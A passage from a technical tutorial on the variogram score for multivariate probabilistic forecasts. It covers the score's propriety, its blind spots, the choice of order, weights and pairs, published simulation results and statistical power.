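Consider one pair and write $T=|Y_i-Y_j|^p$, with mean $m_F$ under the forecast and $m_G$ under the true distribution. The pair's term in the score is $(T-m_F)^2$, which is the squared error of the forecast mean of $T$. Adding and subtracting $m_G$ inside the square and taking the expectation under $G$ gives

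$$\mathbb E_G\big[(T-m_F)^2\big]=\operatorname{Var}_G(T)+(m_G-m_F)^2 ,$$

because the cross term has expectation zero. The forecaster has no influence on the first part. The second is zero if the forecast gives the right mean for $T$, which the true distribution does for every pair at once. Hence the score is proper.

Pic and colleagues derive the same result from two general principles. A proper score stays proper when the same transformation is applied to both the forecast and the observation, and a weighted sum of proper scores is proper if the weights are nonnegative. Here the transformation is $|y_i-y_j|^p$ and the score is squared error.

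The argument requires $T$ to have a finite variance, which holds if the moment of order $2p$ is finite at each location. At $p=0.5$ a finite mean is enough, but $p=2$ requires a finite fourth moment. If the data follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the expected score at order 2 is infinite for every forecast, including the true distribution.

The weights also must not depend on the observations. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022) explain in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* that multiplying a proper score by a weight based on the outcome makes it improper. Suppose an analyst emphasises sharp contrasts by weighting each pair by the square root of the observed difference. In the two-location example, the true standard deviation of the difference is 0.63, but a forecaster who knows this gets the best expected score by reporting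 0.88.

### Calculating the score for a normal forecast

If the forecast is multivariate normal, the difference between two locations is normal as well. Its mean $\delta$ is the difference between the two forecast means, and its variance is $s^2=\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2-2\rho\,\sigma_i\sigma_j$. If $\delta=0$, its absolute moment of order $p$ is

$$\mathbb E|D|^p=s^p\,\frac{2^{p/2}\,\Gamma\!\big(\frac{p+1}{2}\big)}{\sqrt\pi},$$

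where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. The factor after $s^p$ is 0.822 for $p=0.5$, 0.798 for $p=1$ and 1 for $p=2$. If $\delta\neq0$, the right-hand side has an additional factor, ${}_1F_1\big(-\frac p2;\frac12;-\frac{\delta^2}{2s^2}\big)$, where ${}_1F_1$ is Kummer's confluent hypergeometric function, a standard function in mathematical software.

The difference between the two villages has mean 0.10 and variance $0.865+0.909-2\times0.708=0.358$, so $s=0.60$ and the expected square root of the absolute difference is 0.640. If exact instruments read 1.0 and 0.9, the observed square root is $\sqrt{0.1}=0.316$ and the score is $(0.316-0.640)^2=0.105$. Readings of 1.0 and 0.0 score 0.129. The score is practically zero for readings of 1.0 and 0.59, because the square root of their difference is 0.640. It is also practically zero for readings of 10.0 and 9.59, although both are about ten standard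 deviations above the forecast.

Noise in the readings also affects the variogram score. If the new instruments had noise of variance 0.5, the variance of the difference between their readings would be 1.36. Omitting the noise from the forecast would raise the expected score from 0.14 to 0.20.

In the two-location example, every forecast has $\delta=0$, and the true difference has a standard deviation of 0.632. Under the true distribution, the expected square root of the absolute difference is $0.822\times\sqrt{0.632}=0.654$. The expected absolute difference is $0.798\times0.632=0.505$, so the variance of the square root, which no forecaster can remove from the score, is $0.505-0.654^2=0.077$.

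| Forecast | Standard deviation of the difference | Expected square root | Squared gap from 0.654 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 0.63 | 0.654 | 0 | 0.077 |
| independent | 1.41 | 0.978 | 0.105 | 0.182 |
| narrow | 0.32 | 0.462 | 0.037 | 0.114 |
| wide | 1.26 | 0.925 | 0.073 | 0.150 |
| shifted | 0.63 | 0.654 | 0 | 0.077 |

The independent forecast ties with the correct one on the interval score and the CRPS, but it has the worst variogram score. The narrow and wide forecasts also score badly, although their correlation is right, because wrong standard deviations change the typical difference too. So a high variogram score does not by itself show that a model has the wrong dependence. Shuffling the draws within each station, as Howard and Barnes do, helps to distinguish wrong dependence from wrong standard deviations.

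When the forecast is a set of draws, the analyst estimates each expectation by averaging $|x_i-x_j|^p$ over the draws, then compares that average with the observed value. Squaring the gap for each draw and then averaging makes the score improper, as it does for squared error. In the example, the narrow forecast would then score better than the correct one, 0.152 against 0.154. There are 4,950 pairs with 100 held-out locations and about 50 million with 10,000, so the analyst may need to score only a selection of pairs when the test set is large.

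A change of units by a factor $a$ multiplies every variogram score by $a^{2p}$. At $p=0.5$, converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies all scores by 1.8 and leaves percentage differences between models unchanged. This is why *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification* can report relative improvements for the variogram score but only differences for the log score. The percentages include the irreducible part of the score. The independent forecast's score is 136% above the correct forecast's, so even a perfect model could reduce it by only 58%.

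### Different forecasts with the same score

The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends on the forecast only through one number per pair of locations. For example, adding the same constant at every location leaves all differences unchanged, so a forecast that is 1 or 100 degrees too high everywhere has the same score as an otherwise identical forecast with no bias.

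The spread of the level can be wrong as well. Take the correct forecast and add a random error with variance 1 that is the same at both locations. The variance at each location rises to 2 and the covariance to 1.8, which gives a correlation of 0.9. The variance of the difference is still $2+2-2\times1.8=0.4$, as it is under the true distribution, and so the expected score is still 0.077. Two independent values with variance 0.2 also have a difference with variance 0.4. The other two scores separate all these forecasts:

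| Forecast | Variogram score | Interval score, 95% | Joint log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 0.077 | 4.68 | 2.33 |
| shifted | 0.077 | 7.53 | 2.88 |
| variance 2, correlation 0.9 | 0.077 | 5.61 | 2.44 |
| variance 0.2, correlation 0 | 0.077 | 10.14 | 5.23 |

The last forecast has a perfect variogram score, even though it has no dependence between the two locations and has the worst log score in the example so far, apart from the forecast with opposite biases. The true standard deviation of the average of the two locations is 0.95, but this forecast gives 0.32 and the forecast with variance 2 gives 1.38. A good variogram score is therefore weak evidence that a model can forecast an area average, such as total rainfall over a river basin.

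Alexander and colleagues point out that the score also misses errors in the higher moments of the differences. An extreme case is a forecast that location 1 is certain to be 0.43 above location 2. The square root of 0.43 is about 0.654, so this forecast also scores 0.077.

The variogram score uses absolute differences, so it ignores their direction. If a valley is on average 2 degrees warmer than a mountain station, a forecast that has the mountain 2 degrees warmer on average, with the right spread and correlation, gets the same variogram score as the truth. More generally, reversing the sign of every value on a map leaves the score unchanged.

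Some of these ties occur only because there is a single pair of locations. With more locations, a forecast has to match the expected difference for every pair, which rules out most coincidental ties. But a constant bias, a shared random error and a reversal of sign don't change any pair's contribution to the score, so the score cannot detect them however many locations are added.

### Errors that differ between locations

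A bias that varies across the map changes the differences between locations and can raise the score. Shifting the correct forecast up by one unit at location 1 only raises its expected score from 0.077 to 0.174, nearly as high as the independent forecast's. Shifting it up by one unit at location 1 and down by one unit at location 2 raises the expected score to 0.625.

Small biases of this kind barely change the score, however. A forecast that is 0.2 too high at one location scores 0.0774, against 0.0771 for the correct one. When the true mean difference is zero, a small bias changes the expected square root in proportion to the square of the bias. The score squares that change, so it rises roughly with the fourth power of the bias.

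Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, tested the variogram score of order 1 on a bivariate normal distribution with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.71. They adjusted six wrong forecasts so that each had an expected log score 0.35 worse than that of the true distribution. One forecast had a mean 0.77 too high at both locations, and another had a mean 0.32 too high at one and 0.32 too low at the other. They concluded that the variogram score cannot identify a shift in the mean.

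For the common shift, this follows exactly from the definition. For the opposite shifts, the formula gives an expected score of 0.253, compared with 0.213 for the truth. Over the 256 forecasts in each of their runs, that difference is about 3.5 standard errors, which is within the range of 3 to 9 they report for the errors the score did identify. Their conclusion therefore probably applies only to the common shift.

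An error in the dependence can also offset an error in the mean. Suppose location 1 is on average one unit higher than location 2, and the true standard deviations and correlation are 1 and 0.8 as before. A model that gives both locations the same mean can still reach the minimum score by setting the correlation to 0.05. The values then differ as much as they should on average, but the model treats a permanent difference as random.

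At $p=0.5$, the score also barely separates the two forecasts when locations have large permanent differences. If location 1 is 2 units higher on average and both forecasts have the means right, the correct forecast scores 0.056 and the independent one 0.057. The square root is almost a straight line across most of the likely differences, so its average hardly depends on their spread. The gap is much wider at order 2, where the scores are 6.72 and 9.28. Alternatively, the analyst can subtract a fixed reference value for each location, such as its long-term average, from both the forecast and the observations before scoring. The score remains proper because the transformation is the same for both. If the reference values equal the true means, the scores return to 0.077 and 0.182.

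### Adding a score for the marginals

A good variogram score doesn't show that the level of the field is right, so analysts report it with a score for the marginal distributions, usually the CRPS or the interval score. The two kinds of score complement each other well for normal forecasts because, if the mean and variance are right at every location, the variance of the difference between two locations determines their covariance, and the means, variances and covariances determine the whole distribution. At orders below 1, the expected value for a pair with different means can be the same for more than one correlation, which is another reason to subtract the reference values first.

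Ziel and Berk instead combine the variogram score and the CRPS into a single number. They convert the values at each location to percentiles, which removes the marginal distributions and leaves the copula. They then compute the variogram score on those percentiles and multiply it by the average CRPS. Adding the two would be awkward, because the CRPS has the units of the data and the score on percentiles has none. In their simulations, the combined score was worse on average for all six wrong forecasts, including the common shift, than for the correct one, although it did less well in significance tests.

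The percentiles of the observations are hard to compute because they depend on the true marginals, which are unknown. If the analyst uses the forecast's own marginals, a forecast with the wrong spread can get a better percentile score than the true distribution. Ziel and Berk avoid this by ranking the percentiles at each location across all the test forecasts, which makes them evenly spread by construction. This method requires many repeated forecasts for the same locations. With a single map of held-out readings, it is simpler to score the marginals and the differences separately, which also shows which is wrong.

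### The variogram score as a kernel score

The CRPS, the energy score and the variogram score all belong to the family of *kernel scores*. Each starts from a function $k(\mathbf x,\mathbf x')$ that measures how far apart two possible outcomes are and is zero when they are equal. The score is

$$S_k(F,\mathbf y)=\mathbb E_F\,k(\mathbf X,\mathbf y)-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_F\,k(\mathbf X,\mathbf X'),$$

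where $\mathbf X$ and $\mathbf X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the observation, and the second is half the average distance between two draws, which corrects for the forecast's own spread. The score is proper if $k$ is conditionally negative definite, a condition that, among other things, keeps the expected score of any forecast from falling below that of the truth.

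The ordinary distance $|x-x'|$ gives the CRPS, and the distance between two vectors gives the energy score. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel show that the variogram score comes from

$$k(\mathbf x,\mathbf x')=\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\big(|x_i-x_j|^p-|x'_i-x'_j|^p\big)^2 .$$

For one pair with weight 1 and observed value $t$ of $T$, the first term of the kernel score is $\operatorname{Var}_F(T)+(m_F-t)^2$. The second term subtracts half of $2\operatorname{Var}_F(T)$, which leaves $(m_F-t)^2$, the pair's term in the variogram score.

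This kernel is zero for two maps that differ only by a constant or only in sign, so the score cannot distinguish them. The CRPS does not have this weakness at a single location, because it depends on the whole marginal distribution, whereas the variogram score uses only one mean for each pair of locations.

Analysts can also change the kernel to emphasize the most important outcomes. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel transform the forecast and the observations before applying the kernel, for example by raising every value below a flood threshold to the threshold itself. Differences between locations that both stay below the threshold then don't affect the variogram score. The score remains proper because the forecast and the observations go through the same transformation.

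## Choosing the order, weights and pairs for the variogram score

Most of the examples so far used order $p=0.5$, a weight of 1 and a single pair of locations. With real data the analyst has to choose all three, and these choices affect how well the score distinguishes a good forecast from a bad one.

### What the order does

For each pair of locations, the score compares $|y_i-y_j|^p$ with its mean under the forecast. The table shows how the power $p$ changes a few observed differences.

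| Observed difference | $p=0.25$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=1$ | $p=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 2.24 | 5 | 25 |

If the largest difference between paired values is 50 times the smallest, raising both to the power 0.5 reduces the ratio to about 7, and squaring them increases it to 2,500. The score then squares the gap between the observed and expected values of these powers, so at order 2 a few large differences can account for most of the total.

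The order also changes the shape of the distribution. If the difference is normal with mean 0, its square (order 2) has a skewness of 2.8, so most values lie below the mean and a few lie far above it. The skewness is 1.0 at order 1, 0.08 at order 0.5 and −0.5 at order 0.25. At order 0.5 the transformed difference is therefore almost symmetric, and a typical observation lies closer to the mean that the score compares it with.

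Alexander and colleagues look instead at how fast the transformed value changes as the difference grows. For differences near zero, it changes fastest at order 0.5. Above a difference of about 0.40, it changes faster at order 2 than at order 0.5. That threshold is in the units of the data, so it would correspond to a different temperature difference if the analyst converted the readings from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

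The two-location example gives a comparison that does not depend on units. It sets the correct forecast, with correlation 0.8, against two forecasts that have the right marginals but the wrong correlation. The independent forecast, with correlation 0, implies differences 2.2 times as large as they should be, and the forecast with correlation 0.95 implies differences half as large as they should be. The middle columns give the probability that each of these two scores better than the correct forecast on a single observed pair. The last column gives the correct forecast's score, as a multiple of its expected score, when a faulty instrument changes the observed difference to 5.

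| Order | Correlation 0 beats the correct forecast | Correlation 0.95 beats the correct forecast | Score with a faulty reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 35% | 34% | 15 times |
| 0.5 | 29% | 38% | 32 times |
| 1 | 20% | 45% | 139 times |
| 2 | 8% | 57% | 1,891 times |

Order 2 is the best of the four orders at detecting too little correlation and the worst at detecting too much. Most squared differences are well below their mean, so they are closer to a forecast whose expected value is too low. As a result, the forecast with too much correlation scores better on most single pairs at order 2, although it scores worse on average. For this forecast's expected deficit to reach two standard errors, the analyst needs about 57 independent pairs at order 2 and 34 at order 0.5. For the forecast with no correlation, the analyst needs about 2 pairs at order 2 and 12 at order 0.5.

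So no single order is best for normally distributed data. The case for a low order rests on the last column, and it is stronger when the data have heavy tails or contain errors. But an even lower order exaggerates tiny differences. If rounding turns a difference of 0.04 into 0, the transformed value drops by 0.45 at order 0.25, but by only 0.20 at order 0.5.

### Scheuerer and Hamill's experiments

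The simulations in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities* drew observations from a known distribution and scored forecasts with wrong means, variances or correlations. Alexander and colleagues report that the vectors had 5 or 15 components and that the true distribution was Gaussian or Poisson. The simulations compared variogram scores of orders 0.5, 1 and 2 with the energy score and the Dawid–Sebastiani score, averaging each score over the simulated observations.

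Only the variogram score of order 0.5 had no ranking problems. When the true distribution was Poisson, each of the other scores could rank a wrong forecast ahead of the true one. All of these scores are proper, so such errors come from random variation in a finite simulation and are less common for scores that vary less.

In 2013, Pinson and Tastu measured the energy score's weak response to wrong correlations, using two Gaussian variables. The score changed by only 7% even when the forecast treated perfectly correlated variables as uncorrelated. But a small percentage change can be large relative to the random variation in the score. Ziel and Berk concluded that the energy score performed best in their simulations, which seems to contradict Pinson and Tastu.

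Scheuerer and Hamill then scored statistically corrected weather model forecasts of wind speed at five wind parks in Colorado. The variogram score again distinguished correlation structures better than the energy score did. Five sites give only ten pairs, though, so there was little need to choose which pairs to include.

*Matrix-Aware Proper Scoring Rules and Significance Testing for Correlation and Covariance Forecasts* (2026) describes a Python package that uses an order of 0.5 by default because Scheuerer and Hamill recommend it. *Generation and Evaluation of Space-Time Trajectories of Photovoltaic Power* (2016) reports their suggestion to give less weight to pairs with relatively low expected correlation, for example by making the weight inversely proportional to distance. This improves the signal-to-noise ratio and reduces sampling error. The same idea works in time, with smaller weights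 for hours that are further apart.

### A test on financial data

Alexander and colleagues wanted a harder test than forecasts that get one feature of a Gaussian or Poisson distribution wrong. They fitted eight forecasting models to daily exchange rates against the US dollar, US interest rates and commodity indices, with eight series of each. The records start between 1991 and 1999 and end in 2018. Some of the models are based on the historical distribution, and others have volatility that changes from day to day.

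On one day in each quarter, they treated one of the eight models as the truth and drew 5,000 outcomes from its forecast for the next day. They scored all eight forecasts against those outcomes, then repeated this with each of the other models as the truth. This gave about 1,600 simulations for each score.

They measured discrimination in three ways. The mean relative score is the average ratio of a wrong model's score to the true model's score. The error rate is the share of outcomes on which a wrong model scores better than the true one. The discrimination heuristic divides each model's mean score by the true model's and averages the results over the eight models. The first two columns of results in the table come from simulations in which the true model was DCC-GARCH, a model with changing volatilities and correlations. The mean relative scores are for exchange rates only, and the heuristic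 is an average over all data sets and true models.

| Score | Excess of the worst model's score | Error rate | Discrimination heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 25% | 39–42% | 1.23 |
| Variogram score, $p=0.5$ | over 200% | 31–32% | 2.79 |
| Variogram score, $p=1$ | over 100% | 39–42% | 5.30 |
| Variogram score, $p=2$ | unstable | 50–54% | 78.13 |

Order 2 has by far the highest heuristic and also the highest error rate. The heuristic is high partly because the same forecast error raises the score more at higher orders. If a normal forecast makes every difference twice as large as it should be, the expected variogram score rises by 95% at order 0.5, by 175% at order 1 and by 450% at order 2. Outliers also raise the heuristic. In one exchange-rate case, a single ratio in it reached about 4,700 at order 2, against 141 at order 1. Alexander and colleagues therefore regard a high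 heuristic as useful only if the error rate is low.

Averages over 100 outcomes are closer to what an analyst has in practice. With these, orders 0.5 and 1 still sometimes gave a better score to a model that differed from the true one only in having constant correlations. At order 2, every wrong model scored better than the true one at some point. Even with averages over 5,000 outcomes, a wrong model scored better than the true one at order 2 around the end of 2017. Alexander and colleagues conclude that order 0.5 performs best in most settings.

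This evidence is strongest for quantities that, like financial returns, have heavy tails and volatile periods, as rainfall and pollutant concentrations often do. Order 1 is a reasonable alternative for a field that is close to Gaussian, such as temperature after subtracting the seasonal average. The eight series have no locations, so the results don't help in deciding how to treat pairs at different distances.

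### Why distant pairs add little

Suppose the true field has variance 1 and an exponential covariance with a length-scale of 10 km, as on the road with the two villages. A forecast has the right mean and variance but a length-scale of 5 km, so it understates the correlation. The held-out locations are far enough from any instrument that the readings do not affect the forecast. For two locations $h$ km apart, the variance of the difference is then too large by the factor

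$$\frac{1-e^{-h/5}}{1-e^{-h/10}}=1+e^{-h/10}.$$

The factor is close to 2 for neighbouring locations and close to 1 for distant ones. The table splits the wrong forecast's expected score at order 0.5 into an unavoidable part and an extra part caused by its error. The last column divides the extra part by the standard deviation of the difference between the two forecasts' scores.

| Distance | Unavoidable part | Extra part | Extra part in standard deviations |
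|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 0.073 | 0.011 | 0.19 |
| 10 km | 0.137 | 0.0050 | 0.096 |
| 30 km | 0.168 | 0.00014 | 0.014 |

About 174 independent pairs at 30 km provide as much evidence against the wrong forecast as one pair at 2 km. In practice it would take more, because pairs that share a location are not independent.

There are also far more distant pairs than close ones. If 100 held-out locations lie at random in a 100 km by 100 km square, they form 4,950 pairs. About 140 of these are less than 10 km apart, and about 3,900 are more than 30 km apart. With equal weights, the wrong forecast's expected score is only 0.3% higher than that of the true distribution. The difference is 1.4% with inverse-distance weights and about 7% with only the pairs within 10 km.

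These percentages exaggerate how much distant pairs harm a comparison of two models. Both models are scored against the same observations, so most of the unavoidable part cancels when the analyst subtracts one score from the other. It does not cancel in a percentage improvement. The error from estimating a forecast's expected difference with a limited number of draws does not cancel either. With 50 draws, this error adds about 0.003 on average to the score of a pair at 30 km, more than 20 times the extra part that the comparison is meant to detect.

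### Setting the weights

Inverse-distance weights are easy to apply because distances are known before any observations are made. *Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization* (2021) uses them on a global weather grid of 32 by 64 points, with distances measured along the Earth's surface. This grid has about 2.1 million pairs of points.

With inverse-distance weights, a pair of instruments 100 m apart gets 100 times the weight of a pair 10 km apart. A few close pairs can therefore dominate the score, even though the difference between their readings may be mostly measurement noise. Setting a minimum distance in the weight formula, such as 1 km, avoids this.

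Distance stands in for correlation, so pairs can also be weighted directly by their correlations in earlier observations, with the same weights for every model. If the correlations instead come from the model being scored, the model can get a lower score by treating the locations as uncorrelated, and the score is no longer proper.

### Scoring small groups of neighbours

Many recent studies drop distant pairs. *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2022) picks a weather station at random and adds its nearest neighbours to make a group of 5, 10 or 20. It scores the forecasts for that group over a full year, separately for temperature and wind speed, and repeats the procedure 100 times to show how much the result depends on which stations are in the group.

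*Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025) calculates the variogram score on the five nearest stations for each of its 122 stations in western Europe, and calls the result the local variogram score. It mentions inverse-distance weighting as the alternative, but uses groups of five so that its results can be compared with earlier work.

Landry, Gouttevin and colleagues (2026), in *STIPP*, applied the same design to the French Alps, where valleys and ridges create local effects that a weather model's grid cannot resolve. Their machine-learned model, also called STIPP, takes a single weather-model forecast with values every six hours and the last six hours of station readings, and produces 16 draws of the hourly weather at 122 stations for the next 42 hours. They trained it on data from 2019 to 2023 and tested it on data from 2024. They computed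 the variogram score at order 0.5 around every station, separately for each variable, because the score has a poor signal-to-noise ratio for weakly correlated quantities.

| Forecast | Temperature | Humidity | Wind speed | Precipitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model, uncorrected | 1.38 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 2.99 |
| Station-by-station correction, reordered | 0.96 | 2.55 | 2.92 | 2.71 |
| STIPP, trained on the CRPS | 0.45 | 1.54 | 2.47 | 2.07 |
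| STIPP, trained on the energy score | 0.45 | 1.51 | 2.33 | 2.03 |

The method in the second row corrects each station and hour separately, then rearranges the draws to follow patterns in past observations. The methods in the last two rows differ only in training. The CRPS version learned from one hour at a time, and the energy score version from whole 42-hour sequences. Their CRPS values are almost identical, at 0.62 and 0.63 for wind speed, but the energy score version has a 6% better variogram score for wind speed. Landry and colleagues suggest that learning the dependence over time slightly improved the dependence between stations.

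A group of five stations has 10 pairs, so 122 groups give 1,220 terms, compared with 7,381 pairs for the whole network. Some pairs belong to several groups and count several times, which is the same as giving them larger weights. The score stays proper because the weights depend only on the station locations. But stations in dense clusters get more weight, and an isolated station's group may extend far enough to include weakly correlated pairs.

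A score on small groups also doesn't test long-range dependence. A model can reproduce the contrasts between neighbouring valleys and still get the relationship between opposite ends of the region wrong, which matters for the total rainfall over a large basin. An analyst who needs to test both short- and long-range dependence can divide the pairs into distance bands, such as under 10 km, 10 to 30 km and over 30 km, and report a score for each.

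Scoring different sets of pairs separately can show which kind of dependence improves a forecast. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, changed only the dependence in forecasts of several variables at many future times, keeping every marginal distribution fixed. They used one score for pairs of different variables at the same time and another for pairs of different times for the same variable. With 100 draws, adding dependence between variables improved the first score by 4.7% and left the second unchanged, while adding dependence over time improved the second by 21.6% and left the first unchanged. A single score over all pairs would have mixed the two effects. Forecasts for many locations and hours can be scored the same way, with one score for pairs of locations and another for pairs of hours.

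### Conventions that change the number

Software packages differ in their default order and in whether they count each pair once or twice. The function on the Python documentation page *Variogram Score* counts each pair twice and uses order 1 by default. The R function *variogram_score_multivariate* also counts each pair twice but uses order 0.5. The Python package for correlation matrices uses order 0.5 and counts each pair once. The expected scores in the two-location example under each combination are below.

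| Convention | Correct forecast | Independent forecast | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p=0.5$, each pair once | 0.077 | 0.182 | 136% |
| $p=0.5$, each pair twice | 0.154 | 0.364 | 136% |
| $p=1$, each pair once | 0.145 | 0.534 | 268% |
| $p=1$, each pair twice | 0.291 | 1.069 | 268% |

Some programs add up the terms for all pairs of locations, and others average them. A sum grows with the number of locations even if the forecast is equally good everywhere, since 5, 10 and 20 stations have 10, 45 and 190 pairs. Averages can differ too, because dividing the double sum by $d^2$ for $d$ locations includes the $d$ zero terms in which a location is paired with itself. For five stations, this gives 80% of the average over pairs of different locations.

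Changing units affects the score more at higher orders. Converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies the score by 1.8 at order 0.5, by 3.2 at order 1 and by 10.5 at order 2. Comparing the four columns of the French Alps results therefore cannot show whether the model forecasts wind better than temperature. When pairs combine different variables, the analyst has to put them on a common scale first. Choi and colleagues subtract each variable's mean and divide by its standard deviation, both computed only from data before the forecast so that the score stays proper.

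Many studies report a skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the model's score to that of a reference forecast. In the French Alps, the skill of the energy score version relative to the station-by-station correction is 53% for temperature, 41% for humidity, 20% for wind speed and 25% for precipitation. A change of units, double counting and the choice between a sum and an average cancel in this ratio if the study treats both forecasts alike, but the order, the weights and the choice of pairs do not. In the length-scale example, the same error worsened the score by 0.3% or 7% depending on the pairs, so two correctly computed percentages can differ widely.

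### Fixing the choices in advance

An analyst who tries four orders with three sets of weights has twelve scores for each model. If the models are similar, each will probably do best on some of those scores by chance, so reporting only the most favourable one would be misleading. The analyst should write down the order, the weights, the list of pairs, any standardisation and the counting convention before calculating any score on the held-out data.

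Order 0.5 is a sensible default because it did best in both sets of simulations and reduces the effect of faulty readings. For the pairs, inverse-distance weights or groups of neighbours suit most maps, with separate distance bands if the forecast will be used for regional totals. If a large field requires a random sample of pairs, the analyst should use the same sample for every model.

When the choice is unclear, the analyst can run a smaller version of Alexander and colleagues' experiment without using the held-out observations. The analyst simulates readings at the held-out locations from one of the fitted models, scores all the models against them, and counts how often the model that generated the data scores best. Repeating this with each model as the truth shows which order and weights work for that layout of locations.

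## Which forecast errors each score detects

The table gives the expected 95% interval score, joint log score and variogram score of order 0.5 for each of the five forecasts in the two-location example.

| Forecast | Interval score | Joint log score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 4.68 | 2.33 | 0.077 |
| independent | 4.68 | 2.84 | 0.182 |
| narrow | 8.88 | 3.94 | 0.114 |
| wide | 7.84 | 2.96 | 0.150 |
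| shifted | 7.53 | 2.88 | 0.077 |

The correct forecast ties with the independent one on the interval score and with the shifted one on the variogram score, so an analyst who calculated only one of these scores could mistake a wrong forecast for the correct one. Only the correct forecast has the lowest value on both. The joint log score is different for each of the five forecasts.

The interval score and the log score rank the independent forecast best of the four wrong ones, and they rank the wide forecast above the narrow one. The variogram score ranks the independent forecast worst of the four and the narrow forecast above the wide one.

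### Why proper scores rank wrong forecasts differently

Propriety determines where the expected score is lowest, but not how fast it rises away from that point. Suppose a forecast has the right means and correlation, but both standard deviations are $c$ times the true ones. In the two-location example, its expected score exceeds that of the correct forecast by

$$\text{log score: } 2\log c+\frac1{c^2}-1,\qquad\text{variogram score: } 0.428\,(\sqrt c-1)^2 .$$

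Both expressions are zero at $c=1$ and positive everywhere else. As $c$ approaches zero, the excess log score grows without limit, while the excess variogram score never exceeds 0.428. For large $c$, the excess log score grows only logarithmically, while the excess variogram score grows in proportion to $c$. So the log score penalises overconfidence far more than vagueness, and the variogram score does the opposite.

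The narrow forecast's standard deviations are half the true ones. A forecast that is too wide scores equally badly when its standard deviations are 3.6 times the true ones under the log score, 2.3 times under the 95% interval score and 1.7 times under the variogram score. The wide forecast's standard deviations are twice the true ones, so the variogram score ranks it below the narrow forecast and the other two scores rank it above. Neither ranking is wrong, because the scores penalize the two errors differently.

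Suppose two forecasters each issue the exact distribution of the outcome given what they know, and one knows everything the other knows. Every proper score then gives the better-informed forecaster an expected score at least as good as the other's, because that forecaster issues the true distribution given the extra information, and no forecast has a lower expected score than that. The ideal and climatological forecasters from the first section are an example. Pic and colleagues refer to a result of this kind by Holzmann and Eulert from 2014. If two proper scores disagree about which forecaster is better by more than chance would explain, at least one forecast is miscalibrated or each forecaster knows something the other does not.

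### How much data it takes to detect an error

The discussion so far concerns expected scores. An analyst may have too few observations to detect a forecast error from the average score, even if the score is strictly proper. The usual measure of a score's ability to detect errors is *power*, the probability that a statistical test detects an error of a given size.

Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, measured the power of five scores against 19 kinds of error. For each observation, they subtract the true distribution's score from the wrong forecast's score. If this difference has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a test at the 5% level on the average of $n$ independent observations has a power of about

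$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt n\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}-1.645\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. To detect the error 80% of the time, $\sqrt n\,\mu/\sigma$ must be about 2.49.

If a forecast's mean at one location is $\delta$ standard deviations too high, the difference in log scores has mean $\delta^2/2$ and standard deviation $\delta$, so $\mu/\sigma=\delta/2$. With 30 observations, the log score detects the error 80% of the time if $\delta=0.91$. Marcotte and colleagues use this value, setting the size of every error so that the log score has 80% power with 30 observations. They then ask how often the other scores detect the same error. The errors become very small when there are many variables. For example, a bias shared by all variables is 0.23 standard deviations with 16 variables and 0.014 with 4,096.

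The table shows some of the results. Each figure is the highest power that a score reached with any number of draws, averaged over problems with 16 to 4,096 variables. The CRPS is averaged over the variables. Ranges cover tests in which the standard deviation was too large or too small.

| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score | Dawid–Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
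| Wrong mean, one variable | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Wrong mean, all variables | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Wrong standard deviation, one variable | 0.40–0.67 | 0.11–0.28 | 0.66–0.70 | 0.30–0.53 |
| Wrong standard deviation, all variables | 0.45–0.52 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.31–0.64 |
| Skewness missing | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Correlation among all variables missing | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
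| Correlation within separate pairs missing | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| One peak forecast instead of two | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The CRPS does not measure correlation, so its 0.08 in those rows is what a score reaches by chance. This is above the test's 5% false alarm rate because choosing the best number of draws raises the rate a little. Compared with 0.08, the variogram score does not detect a bias shared by all variables, as its definition implies, and none of the four scores detects a missing second peak. The CRPS and the variogram score do well in different rows, which supports the advice to report them together. The Dawid–Sebastiani score is best at detecting correlation errors, but those tests used normal data, which suits a score built from means and covariances.

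Marcotte and colleagues call the set of conditions under which a score reaches a given power its *region of reliability*. For a wrong mean, the CRPS and the energy score reach 80% power with up to 32 variables and at least 1,024 draws. With fewer draws than variables, their power falls below 20%, and matching the log score would take about 300 observations instead of 30. For missing correlations, the regions are much smaller:

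- The Dawid–Sebastiani score reaches 80% only with 32 variables and 16,384 draws.
- The energy score reaches 50% only with 16 variables and at least 8,192 draws.
- The variogram score reaches 20% with up to 128 variables, but it does so with any number of draws.

A weather ensemble with 50 members, scored jointly at 500 stations, is far outside the first two regions.

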